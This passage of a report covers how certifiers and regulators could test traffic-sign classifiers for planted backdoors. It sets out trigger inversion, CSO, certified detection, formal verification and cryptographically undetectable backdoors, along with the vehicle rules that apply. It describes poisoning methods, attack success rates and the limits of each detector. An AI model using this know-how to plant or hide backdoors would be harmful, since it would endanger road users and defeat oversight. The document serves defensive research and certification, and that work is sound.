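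To find out what the misjudged models had in common, the researchers then compared them, for each training setting, with 10,000 random groups of the same number of models. In several rounds, but not all, the misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes. The researchers had expected such training to make planted triggers harder to find by trigger inversion, and this result suggests that it can also make clean models harder to judge correctly. However, many models with the same settings were judged correctly. The researchers also tested many settings separately, so some of the links they found may be due to chance.

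#### Patches on clean traffic-sign models

A second TrojAI experiment tested whether clean models have weaknesses like planted triggers. The researchers used the traffic-sign models from Round 11, which classify images of 256 by 256 pixels. For each model, they computed the patch that best made it confuse one kind of sign with another. They tried three patch sizes in the background and three on the sign, and repeated each attack five times from different random starting points. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of its area, similar in size to the coloured polygons that TrojAI had planted as triggers.

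Large background patches worked very well on both clean and backdoored models, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Small background patches typically worked less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign worked more often, and with these some backdoored models stood out, with success rates above 80%.

In these cases, the researchers found that many of the patches reproduced the planted backdoor. When the attack started from a class that the planted trigger affected, 73% of these patches led to the attacker's target class. Most looked similar to the original trigger. Without the patches that overlapped with a planted backdoor, the attack had similar success rates on clean and backdoored models.

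They also replaced the computed patches with black ones, random noise and signs the model had never seen. Small patches of noise or unknown signs placed on the sign almost always worked less than 10% of the time, and small black patches only occasionally exceeded that. So covering part of a sign rarely had the effect of a trigger.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the program's results and were less severe than planted triggers, which almost always worked. This seems to conflict with the 93.8% success rate of Tao and colleagues' patch. But the TrojAI models had adversarial training of varying strength, and the patches had to work on signs in simulated rain and fog, whereas Tao and colleagues tested ordinary networks on unaltered photographs. A manufacturer's network could resemble either group, so the certifier can't assume that the network's natural weaknesses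 will be mild.

#### Weaknesses that are not patches

Natural triggers can also be circumstances, such as the time of day. The Johns Hopkins researchers proposed a way to find these by comparing error rates within one class. Let $p$ be the error rate on $n$ images with some feature, $p'$ the error rate on $n'$ images without it, and $p^*$ the error rate on both groups together. They compute

$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}.$$

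If a network misreads 12 of 200 stop signs at dusk and 20 of 1,000 by day, $S$ is about 3.2, which is unlikely to be due to chance in a single comparison. When the researchers tried the method on satellite images, the error rate for military facilities between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times, with $|S| = 14.3$. They searched many time windows and kept the most extreme one, which inflates the score, but hardly enough to explain a value that high.

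A certifier could run the same comparison on traffic signs if her photographs came with records of the weather, time and place. The researchers had not yet tested whether models with high scores also cause more false alarms.

### Is it an error to reject such a model?

If the test is meant to find tampering, rejecting a network because of a natural backdoor is an error. The manufacturer would have to investigate its suppliers and staff for something that nobody did. The Johns Hopkins researchers prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" for this reason, since "trojan" implies intent. Rejecting every network that has a natural backdoor would also be useless for telling networks apart, because Tao and colleagues found at least one in each of the 56 networks they examined.

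However, how a weakness arose makes little difference to road safety. Tao and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit natural backdoors just as they exploit planted ones, using a copy of the network and a few images, without access to the training data. A passer-by could also put a harmful sticker on a sign by accident, although the TrojAI results suggest that this is unlikely unless the pattern is very specific. According to Reese and colleagues, one benefit of some detection methods is that they can help find and fix safety flaws in untampered models.

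Both views are reasonable, and the certifier can accommodate them by reporting two findings. The first is that a particular sticker of a given size makes the network misread a given share of signs. This finding holds whether or not somebody planted the weakness. She could reject the network if the sticker is small enough and works often enough to breach limits fixed in advance. The second finding is that somebody tampered with the network, which needs more evidence.

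She could look for that evidence by trying the reconstructed trigger on her reference models, which were trained on trusted images of the same signs. If it also works on them, it probably exploits a natural weakness that the networks share. If it works only on the manufacturer's network, tampering becomes more likely. The transfer that Tao and colleagues observed supports this approach, but they tested it on CIFAR-10, and some natural backdoors may be specific to one network.

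A person can also inspect the image changes that fool a classifier. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, made classifiers less sensitive to random noise and then computed large, misleading changes to ordinary pictures. For backdoored classifiers, these changes often contained dense patches of colour related to the planted trigger, and people could turn those patches into new triggers that worked as well as the original or better. Such patches were much rarer for clean classifiers, and the researchers report that the method did not break those classifiers.

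This suggests that a planted backdoor leaves a more visible weakness than ordinary training does. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their expertise may have helped them choose the right patches, although users in their study also did well. The method only works for patch triggers, so a clean result would not rule out a backdoor whose trigger changes the whole image.

Whatever the cause, the manufacturer can try to repair the network. Tao and colleagues retrained networks on images containing the natural triggers they had found. The retraining removed the weaknesses they studied and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

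### Removing a class's own features from the search

Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), a method from December 2025, is designed to prevent false alarms from classes with strong features. In a backdoored network, the target class's score comes partly from its ordinary features and partly from the trigger, while the other classes' scores come only from their ordinary features. If the search avoids these features, the other classes should lose most of their score and the target class should keep the part that comes from the trigger.

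Suppose a detector gives most classes a score of about 20. A distinctive class with no backdoor scores 30, and the backdoor's target class scores 32, of which 14 comes from the trigger, so the two are hard to tell apart. If CSO removes nine-tenths of every ordinary contribution, most classes fall to about 2 and the distinctive class to 3, but the target class still scores almost 16.

CSO first identifies which features belong to a class. The layers up to the last convolutional one, near the end of the network, turn an image $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$. Using ten clean images per class, CSO finds a mask $v_t$ with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. It selects the mask so that the network still recognises class $t$ from the selected features but not from the rest.

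The program then runs an existing detector with an added penalty. For an image $x'$ that the detector is trying out, the penalty is

$$C_t(x')=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(h(x'),\,v_t\odot h(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $D_t$ is the set of clean images of class $t$ and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. The cosine measures how closely two lists of features point in the same direction. A yellow diamond would resemble real priority-road signs and incur a high penalty, so the search has to look for something else. An arbitrary sticker that the attacker chose should resemble them much less.

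The researchers added CSO to three detectors, Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and MMBD, and tested them on GTSRB. PT-RED looks for the smallest change that can be added to the whole image, and MMBD looks for the input that gives one class the largest lead over the next-highest class. They ran each detector five times on ten clean networks and on ten backdoored networks per attack. A detection counted only if the detector also identified the right target class. Each detection rate below is an average over eight attacks.

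| Detector | False alarms, without → with CSO | Detection rate, trigger works on all classes | Detection rate, trigger works on seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 38% → 26% | 64% → 73% | 50% → 65% |
| PT-RED | 58% → 34% | 60% → 70% | 32% → 49% |
| MMBD | 24% → 14% | 64% → 83% | 46% → 79% |

False alarms fell and detections rose for all three detectors, whereas a higher threshold would have reduced both. The attacks were unusually hard to detect because the researchers tampered with as few training images as they could while keeping a high attack success rate. For the ordinary patch trigger, this was 0.1% of the images, or about 39 in GTSRB. MMBD found 78% of those backdoors with CSO and 52% without it.

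The drop in false alarms is less certain than the rise in detections. MMBD produced 12 false alarms in 50 runs without CSO and 7 with it. Each network accounts for five runs, so a different verdict on one network could explain the whole difference. On CIFAR-10, adding CSO to Neural Cleanse increased the false alarm rate from 28% to 30%.

An attacker who knows about CSO could choose a trigger that resembles the target class. In a CIFAR-10 experiment on this attack, pieces of a dog's face served as the trigger for the class "dog", and MMBD with CSO still found the backdoor in at least 90% of runs. It found only 36% of the backdoors from a GTSRB attack whose trigger differs from image to image.

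CSO doesn't reduce the number of classes a certifier has to test, and a false-alarm rate of 14% is still high for an acceptance test. She would have to calibrate the threshold on clean reference models with the penalty in place, because the penalty changes their scores. She would also have to fix the penalty's strength beforehand, because the false-alarm rate varies with it. On CIFAR-10, MMBD with CSO wrongly flagged clean networks in 4% of runs at the strength the researchers chose and in 16% at a quarter of that strength.

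## Tests that come with a guarantee

The detection rates in the previous sections come from experiments on particular networks and triggers, and may not hold for the network a manufacturer submits. Two methods can provide guarantees about the network under test. The certified backdoor detector (CBD) always flags a backdoor that meets a stated condition, and its false-alarm rate has an upper limit. Formal verification tries to prove that no trigger of a given size works on more than a given share of images.

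### Local dominant probability

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, assume that a practical trigger has to keep working when the image is noisy. If the trigger also changes the image very little, the clean image must lie close to many images that the network assigns to the target class. Random noise will then often push the clean image into that class.

To measure this, CBD takes one image $x_k$ from each of the $K$ classes, makes 1,024 noisy copies of it and counts how the network classifies them. The noise $\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_j(x_k)$ be the share of copies of $x_k$ that the network assigns to class $j$. The local dominant probability (LDP) is the largest average share that any class receives:

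$$s = \max_j\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_j(x_k).$$

Here is an invented network with four classes and a backdoor whose target is "speed limit":

| Noisy copies of | Read as stop | Read as yield | Read as no entry | Read as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Yield | 5% | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| No entry | 5% | 5% | 50% | 40% |
| Speed limit | 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% |
| **Average** | 16% | 16% | 16% | **51%** |

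The LDP is 51%. If a clean network's errors under noise were spread evenly, every class would average 25%, the lowest possible LDP with four classes. With the 43 classes of GTSRB, the lowest possible LDP is 2.3%.

The calculation uses only the network's answers, so a certifier can do it with query access.

### A threshold from clean networks

To decide which values are too high, CBD uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new score among scores from known clean cases. The certifier trains $N$ clean reference models of the same design on her own photographs and computes the LDP of each. If $r$ of them score lower than the submitted network, she calculates

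$$q = 1-\frac{1+r}{N+1}$$

and flags the network if $q$ is at most $\alpha$, which Xiang and colleagues set to 5%.

With 100 reference models, CBD flags a network that scores higher than at least 95 of them. If a clean submitted network is comparable to the reference models, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks. Six of these ranks trigger a flag, so the false-alarm rate is $6/101$, or 5.9%. Unlike the threshold of 2 in Neural Cleanse, CBD's threshold does not assume a normal distribution. It also accounts for the number of classes, because each reference score is the highest of 43 averages.

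Reference models trained on few images sometimes have a very high LDP, which raises the threshold and can hide backdoors. CBD therefore lets the certifier treat the $m$ highest scores as outliers. If she disregards 20 of 100, a network fails when it scores higher than 76 reference models. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate rises accordingly. As the number of reference models grows, the limit approaches

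$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{N} = 0.05+0.95\times 0.2 = 24\%.$$

With only 100 reference models, the false-alarm rate also depends on which ones she trained. The theorem implies that in 95% of cases the rate stays below about 32% if she ignores 20 scores, and below about 10% if she ignores none.

### Which backdoors CBD always flags

The detection guarantee depends on two properties of the trigger. Its size $\Delta$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its noise resistance $\pi$ is the share of noisy triggered copies that the network still assigns to the target class. Both refer to the worst case among the $K$ images, meaning the largest $\Delta$ and the smallest $\pi$. If $S$ is the LDP threshold, CBD always flags the backdoor when

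$$\Delta < \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-S)-\Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The table shows the largest trigger size the guarantee covers at $\sigma = 1.15$, a noise level that Xiang and colleagues used for GTSRB. The thresholds are invented.

| LDP threshold | Trigger with 90% noise resistance | Trigger with 60% noise resistance |
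|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 2.08 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 2.95 | 1.77 |

A lower threshold extends the guarantee to larger triggers, but it also makes the test reject more clean networks. A test that rejects every network is guaranteed to detect every backdoor, so a detection guarantee is useful only if the false-alarm rate is also limited.

The certifier can't check the condition for a submitted network, because she doesn't know its trigger. But if the network passes, she can conclude that it has no backdoor that satisfies the inequality. Many stickers don't satisfy it. A 4-by-4-pixel sticker that changes every colour value by half the scale has a size of about 3.5, larger than any entry in the table.

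### Certified and measured detection rates

Xiang and colleagues trained 50 backdoored and 50 clean networks on each of four image sets. The triggers were random patterns of size 0.75 or less. On GTSRB, such a pattern changed about a quarter of the pixels, each by at most 12 steps out of 255. The certified rate is the share of backdoored networks that met the condition for guaranteed detection.

| Image set | Classes | Detected | Certified | False alarms |
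|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 43 | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 72% | 40% | 10% |

These are the best results over several noise levels and values of $m$. A certifier has to fix both in advance and should therefore expect somewhat lower rates. For triggers between 0.75 and 1.5 in size, CBD still detected up to 100% of the backdoors on GTSRB, but the certified rate was at most 68%.

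In a second experiment, the researchers chose the noise level using only the reference models, as a certifier would. They trained 20 GTSRB networks for each of three common triggers. The certified rates are in brackets.

| Detector | False alarms | Patch of 2 by 2 pixels | Faint chessboard | Blended noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 20% | 50% | 75% | 20% |
| K-Arm | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
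| CBD, no scores disregarded | 0% | 75% (5%) | 95% (80%) | 80% (20%) |
| CBD, 20 of 100 disregarded | 0% | 90% (15%) | 95% (85%) | 95% (35%) |

CBD detected most of the patches, but the guarantee covered at most 3 of the 20. This gap is serious because patches are probably the most important triggers for road signs. K-Arm, another trigger-inversion method, found every backdoor, but it comes with no guarantee, and the researchers had set its threshold using networks they knew to be clean or backdoored.

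CBD had no false alarms on GTSRB, although the theoretical limit on its false-alarm rate was 24%. On CIFAR-10, ignoring 20 reference scores raised the rate from 0% to 25%, so a certifier should allow for a rate near the limit.

The test takes little compute for small images. One GTSRB reference model took 39 seconds to train and 8 seconds to score on a single graphics card, so 100 of them take about 80 minutes. A TinyImageNet model took 41 minutes to train.

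### What CBD assumes

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The backdoor has one trigger and one target class | The guarantee does not apply |
| The trigger works on every kind of sign | A trigger that works only on stop signs affects one of the 43 images, so it can raise the LDP by at most 2.3 points |
| The trigger is small and resists noise | CBD may miss the backdoor |
| The reference models are clean and have the same design as the submitted network | The threshold may be too high or too low |
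| The reference models tend to have at least as high an LDP as clean submitted networks | The false-alarm rate can exceed its limit |

CBD makes no assumption about how the attacker planted the backdoor. The guarantee holds even if he controlled the whole training run.

WaNet, whose warping trigger differs from image to image, violates the assumption about noise, and CBD can't detect it. Xiang and colleagues argue that such an attack would rarely survive in practice. When they classified 1,024 noisy copies of each image and took a majority vote, WaNet's success rate dropped quickly and accuracy hardly changed. This defense helps on the road only if the car takes a similar vote for every sign it sees, which requires much more computation than classifying the sign once.

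The last assumption in the table held on all four image sets. The reference models were trained on far fewer images than the networks under test, so noise made them misclassify images more easily and their LDP was higher. The researchers also checked whether uneven class sizes cause false alarms. They trained 20 clean SVHN networks on balanced data and another 20 with 4,400 extra images in one class. The average LDP was 0.445 for the balanced group and 0.429 for the other, a difference that chance can easily explain.

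A manufacturer's training settings may matter more. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that they caused false alarms in a different detector, which examines how further training changed a model's weights. The detector produced no false alarms when all the models shared one training recipe, but it flagged 2 of 6 clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights). Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms. Training settings may not affect CBD's scores in the same way, because CBD measures something else.

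Conformal thresholds also work with other detectors. *IDEA* (2026), a paper on backdoors in AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, compares six earlier detectors. None had a proven false-alarm limit for a finite number of samples when first published, and the researchers added conformal thresholds to all six for their experiments. A conformal threshold for Neural Cleanse would limit its false alarms, but it would not guarantee that the test detects anything.

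*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) reverses the method for training data that pair images with text. It ranks a new sample among samples that are probably poisoned and limits the chance that a poisoned sample passes as clean. Testing whole networks this way would require reference models with backdoors like the attacker's, and a certifier can't know what the attacker's backdoor looks like.

### Proving that no small trigger exists

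Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, try to prove that a network has no backdoor of a specified kind. The user chooses a target class, a trigger size such as 3 by 3 pixels and a success rate such as 90%. The program then tries to show that no pattern of that size, at any fixed position, makes the network assign at least 90% of images to the target class. Trying every pattern is impossible, since even a greyscale patch of nine pixels has about $5\times 10^{21}$ versions. The program works as follows:

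1. Draw a few random images, for example five.
2. Choose a position for the patch and treat its nine pixels as unknown values between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could take. This technique is known as abstract interpretation.
4. If the target class's highest possible score on any of the images is below another class's lowest possible score, no patch at this position can fool all five images. Otherwise, ask a constraint solver whether a single patch could satisfy the conditions for all five.
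5. If the solver can't rule this out, search for a patch that really works.
6. Repeat for every position, then draw new images and start again.

The calculated ranges include every value the network can produce, but also some that it can't. Suppose one unit computes $x$ and another $1-x$, where $x$ is an unknown pixel value between 0 and 1. Their sum is always 1, but a program that records only each unit's range would calculate a range of 0 to 2. Pham and Sun use DeepPoly, a method that avoids this error by also recording linear formulas, but it still has to approximate the curved functions inside a network. A finding that no patch works on the five images is therefore reliable, but the analysis may suggest a trigger that doesn't exist. If it suggests one and the search then finds no working patch, the result for these images is inconclusive.

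The repeated draws extend the result from five images to images in general. A trigger with a 90% success rate fools the classifier on all five random images with a probability of at least $0.9^5$, or 59%. If such a trigger existed, the program could prove at most about 41% of the draws free of triggers. If the program proves a much larger share trigger-free, the trigger almost certainly doesn't exist. In an example with error rates of 1%, the program needed 95 draws for one target class, the minimum at these settings, and 188 for another.

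### Network sizes and inconclusive runs

Pham and Sun tested 51 networks that classify handwritten digits, all trained on clean data. Forty-five had three to five hidden layers with 10 to 50 units each. The other six included one with 1,024 units per layer and three small convolutional networks.

They first checked whether a patch of 3 by 3 pixels could fool a network on all 100 images in a fixed set. With ten target classes per network, this made 510 tasks. The program completed the proof for 455 and left 55 (11%) unproven. On a 16-core computer, the small networks took between 14 seconds and almost six hours, and the six others took between 6 minutes and 4 hours.

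This first result is weaker than it looks, because a backdoor doesn't need to work on every image. The GTSRB backdoor that Wang and colleagues used to test Neural Cleanse had a success rate of 97.4%. A trigger with that rate would work on all of 100 random images only about 7% of the time, so a network could pass this check and still have a backdoor that is useful to an attacker.

The full method with repeated draws deals with this but takes much longer. Pham and Sun ran it on six of the small networks, with a limit of two hours per target class for three-layer networks and ten hours for five-layer ones. The table gives the average time per target class. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are the functions the units apply to their inputs.

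| Network (hidden layers × units) | 90% success rate, 5 images | 90%, 10 images | 80%, 5 images | 80%, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3 × 10 | 32 min | 47 min | 56 min | 69 min |
| ReLU, 5 × 50 | 5.7 h | 8.2 h | 9.2 h | 10 h (limit) |
| Sigmoid, 3 × 10 | 47 min | 59 min | 93 min | 93 min |
| Sigmoid, 5 × 50 | 7.9 h | 9.8 h | 10 h (limit) | 10 h (limit) |
| Tanh, 3 × 10 | 114 min | 105 min | 51 min | 26 min |
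| Tanh, 5 × 50 | 10 h (limit) | 10 h (limit) | 10 h (limit) | 10 h (limit) |

Where the average time equals the limit, all ten runs must have timed out. That makes 70 of the 240 runs inconclusive, and others also timed out. The best setting was a 90% success rate with five images, which produced proofs for 39 of the 40 target classes of the ReLU and sigmoid networks. Ruling out triggers with an 80% success rate is harder because it requires more draws.

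In the small tanh network, the program found triggers for two target classes that worked on at least 80% of images, although nobody had planted them. These are natural backdoors, so finding a trigger does not prove tampering.

Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks with a white square as the trigger. The backdoor worked well enough in 33 of them, and the search recovered the exact square in all 33, taking about 50 seconds on average. Their task was easier than a certifier's because they chose images on which they knew the trigger worked.

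A traffic-sign network would take much more computation to test. The computation needed for abstract interpretation grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of units in the widest layer, so going from 50 to 1,000 units can multiply it by 8,000. GTSRB also has 43 target classes instead of ten. ResNet-18, which the German trial audited, has 18 layers and is far larger than any network in these experiments.

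### What the proof covers

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The trigger fits inside the chosen patch | The proof does not cover larger triggers, and choosing a larger patch makes an inconclusive result more likely |
| The trigger has the same pixels in the same position on every image | The proof does not cover warps, reflections or other triggers that adapt to the image |
| The trigger works on all source classes | The certifier has to repeat the proof with images from one class at a time |
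| The certifier has the weights and the network is small | Without the weights she can't start, and with a large network the program runs out of time |
| The random images resemble those the car will see | The success rate on the road may differ from the one in the proof |

The method needs no reference models, so the manufacturer's training settings can't distort a threshold.

The proof assumes the sticker's pixels are identical in every image, but a real sticker's appearance changes with distance, angle and light. The proof therefore rules out a physical sticker only if one fixed digital version of it would also reach the chosen success rate.

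Later work deals with other triggers. In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) certify networks against a single change applied to every image. They combine linear bounds like those of DeepPoly with integer programming, a form of exact optimisation. They report that the certificate can also identify a backdoor's target classes. *Cert-SSB* (2025) deals with triggers that differ from image to image, but it is a defence, not an acceptance test. It describes deterministic proofs as difficult to scale to large networks and methods based on random noise as more practical.

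### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give some classifiers a backdoor that no efficient test can find. An efficient test is one that still finishes in a realistic time as networks grow.

This is consistent with CBD's guarantee. If no efficient test can distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones, CBD must flag both at practically the same rate. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would detect about 5% of these backdoors. But CBD flags every backdoor that meets its condition, so nearly all undetectable backdoors must not meet that condition. The limit on false alarms still holds because it applies only to clean networks.

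Pham and Sun's proofs also remain valid, because they rule out a fixed patch, whereas the theorem concerns backdoors that can alter each image differently. A certifier might want a stronger proof that no slight change of any kind can fool the network. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a significant obstacle to such proofs. An efficient program that certified the clean networks would also certify the backdoored ones, since it can't tell them apart, and the backdoored networks' certificates would be false. An efficient program that never issues a false certificate must therefore return "inconclusive" for nearly all the clean networks of this kind.

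The theorem concerns an attacker who trains the network, which gives more control than a labelling contractor has, so searching for ordinary backdoors can still be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably detectable, citing the spectral signatures of Tran and colleagues.

The result applies to any classifier if the certifier can only query it. If she can inspect the weights and training data, the 2022 proofs cover only certain simple models, such as networks with one hidden layer, and not the deep networks that classify traffic signs.

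Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, have since extended the theory to a large class of deep networks. They show that even a test with unlimited computing power could hardly tell backdoored networks from honestly trained ones by their weights. However, their backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs for which the network gives unusually similar outputs, which is not the same as making it read a stop sign as a chosen speed limit.

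Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training instead of searching the finished network for a backdoor. The trainer would prove mathematically that they ran an agreed training procedure correctly. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The approach works best when the trainer provides only computing power. A car manufacturer usually buys a supplier's expertise as well, so the supplier chooses the procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case to future work.

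## What vehicle standards and law require

No vehicle rule in force in late 2026 appears to require a backdoor test for traffic-sign classifiers, or to set a detection rate or false-alarm rate for such a test. Manufacturers must assess cyber risks and manage their suppliers, and both duties can cover tampered training data. But the manufacturer and the approval authority mostly decide what evidence is enough. An article of the EU AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning, but it does not apply directly to type-approved cars.

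### Who would run the test

In Europe, Japan and other countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new model. A government approval authority grants it and usually leaves the examination to a technical service, such as a TÜV company in Germany. The approval covers a type of vehicle, so the examiners look at documents and sample cars rather than every car produced. Countries that apply the same regulation under a 1958 UN agreement recognise each other's approvals. In this system, the technical service would be the certifier that runs or supervises a backdoor test.

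In the United States, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority approves the vehicles before sale. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can buy and test cars, investigate suspected defects and order recalls. No federal standard covers poisoned training data. The manufacturer or a laboratory it hires would therefore run any backdoor test, and NHTSA would probably examine the network only after something had gone wrong.

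A manufacturer that trained its own network can use every test, including those that need the training data, but it also benefits from a lenient threshold. A manufacturer that bought its network from a supplier may have no more access than an outside certifier.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans to take comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists the possible chapters, including safety cases and advanced testing methods. None of the chapter titles mentions cybersecurity or training data.

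### UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155 on cyber security comes closest to covering an attacker who tampers with training data. It is binding in countries that apply it, and the EU has required it for all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must first get its cyber security management system certified, for up to three years at a time, and then get each vehicle type approved.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) doesn't mention AI, training data or poisoning, but some of its general duties could cover them. The last column of the table gives examples of evidence a manufacturer might offer, none of which the regulation specifically requires.

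| Paragraph | Duty | Possible evidence on tampered data |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3.2 | Identify and manage risks from suppliers | Records of who took and labelled the images |
| 7.3.3 | Carry out an exhaustive risk assessment | An entry for poisoned training data |
| 7.3.4 | Implement proportionate mitigations | File hashes and blind relabelling of a random sample |
| 7.3.6 | Test the security measures before approval | Results of trigger inversion on the finished network |

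An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. It uses the word "backdoors" only for a way into the servers that support the vehicles. However, item 27.1 covers hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack", and a backdoored network from a supplier fits that description. The corresponding mitigation is to follow best practices in software and hardware development, but the annex sets no test or limit for this. Manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk that the annex doesn't list.

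The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped the risk assessment, failed to protect against an identified risk or did too little testing. A technical service could therefore object if a manufacturer bought its labels from an outside contractor and never considered poisoned data. Insisting on a particular detector would be harder, because the testing only has to be "appropriate and sufficient".

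The authority or technical service also has to test a sample of the documented security measures on a vehicle, alone or together with the manufacturer, concentrating on high risks. This works for a measure such as blocking unauthorised software, but the car contains only the classifier's trained weights, not its training data. To check whether anyone relabelled 3,000 training images, the technical service has to examine the data at the manufacturer.

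Under the regulation, manufacturers and suppliers can't cite trade secrets to withhold information that the checks require, although the authority must treat it as confidential. If the authority doesn't receive enough information to assess the vehicle's cyber security, it must refuse approval. It is debatable whether "enough" includes the full training set. A manufacturer could offer the relabelling results instead, and the technical service would then have to trust that the sample was random.

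#### How an error rate could enter without a new regulation

Each authority chooses its own methods and criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's measures are adequate. It must share these with the other authorities through a database called DETA before it grants its first approval and whenever it changes its method. The entry must explain what minimum performance levels the authority adopted for each requirement.

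If an authority required a sign classifier to pass trigger inversion at a threshold that rejects 5% of clean reference models, it would upload this criterion, and other authorities would have 14 days to comment. If they couldn't settle a disagreement, a UN working party would agree on a common interpretation. An error rate could therefore become part of approval practice without an amendment to the regulation, though one authority could not easily keep an unusual requirement for long.

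#### Changes after approval

Type approval covers a whole vehicle type, which the regulation defines by the manufacturer's designation and the essential aspects of the vehicle's electronics and external interfaces. Two cars of the same type can therefore run differently trained networks, but a test result applies to only one set of weights.

The manufacturer must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance in cyber security. The authority can then accept the change or order a further assessment. Retraining a classifier on newly purchased images should count as such a modification, because the new images could introduce a backdoor. But a manufacturer that regards retraining as a routine update to improve accuracy might not report it.

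### Rating the threat under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 is the industry standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. It is voluntary, but the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority, writes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of UN Regulation 155 map closely onto it. A manufacturer that follows the standard can use the resulting documents as evidence for its approval.

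Clause 15 describes how to analyse a threat. Applied to a labelling contractor who plants a backdoor, the analysis would go roughly as follows:

1. Identify what needs protection, here the integrity of the training labels and the network's weights.
2. Describe the threat: the contractor labels stickered stop signs "speed limit".
3. Rate the harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy.
4. Work out the attack path, from the altered labels to the sticker on a real sign.
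5. Rate how feasible the attack is, for example by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires.
6. Combine harm and feasibility into a risk value.
7. Decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

The harm from a misread sign depends on how the car uses the reading. A false speed limit on a display may confuse the driver, while a car that acts on it could drive through a junction without stopping. Two manufacturers could therefore install the same network and reach different risk values.

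The standard's feasibility rating depends on how hard an attack is, so a manufacturer could not call this one infeasible merely because nobody has found a planted backdoor in the wild. The attack is fairly easy for a contractor who already has access to the labels. The experiments with class subspace orthogonalization planted patch backdoors in GTSRB by altering about 39 images.

Clause 7 covers how customers and suppliers divide cybersecurity work, so a manufacturer could use it to put provenance records or a label audit into a contract. The standard doesn't prescribe particular technical solutions. A manufacturer that rates the risk as low can accept it, explain why, and run no backdoor test.

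### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks

The two main safety standards were written for causes of failure other than tampering. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but can't handle the situation, such as a camera facing low sun, and it explicitly leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards.

| Why the car misreads a stop sign | Standard that mainly applies |
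|---|---|
| A memory fault corrupts the network's weights | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun makes the letters unreadable | ISO 21448 |
| A sticker happens to confuse an untampered network | ISO 21448 |
| Somebody trained the network to respond to the sticker | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The cases in the last two rows are hard to tell apart in practice. ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering condition" for circumstances that lead an inadequate system into hazardous behaviour. A sticker that activates a natural backdoor fits this definition. Trigger inversion doesn't reveal whether somebody planted the weakness, so a certifier who finds such a sticker doesn't know which standard applies.

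If testing shows that a sticker causes a recognition error, a manufacturer's separate safety and security teams could each leave the problem to the other. The safety team might treat it as an attack, and the security team might treat it as an ordinary recognition error. ISO 26262 reduces this risk by requiring communication channels between functional safety and cybersecurity. The safety team could sensibly assess how the sticker affects the vehicle on the road while the security team investigates where the weakness came from.

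One could also argue that a backdoor is a fault under ISO 26262, because the network doesn't do what its specification requires. The standard's methods are still poorly suited to backdoors, since they don't account for an attacker who hides the fault from the tests.

#### Numbers for hardware but not for software

ISO 26262 gives target failure rates for random hardware failures, but not for backdoors. For the highest risk level, ASIL D, the usual target is fewer than $10^{-8}$ dangerous random hardware failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours of operation.

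This target applies to components that fail at random, such as memory chips. A software fault is present in every copy from the start, so the standard calls for reviews, tests and other development measures instead of a failure rate. A backdoor is likewise present in every car that uses the network. A test bench cannot measure how often it will cause an error, because that depends on when and where somebody displays the trigger.

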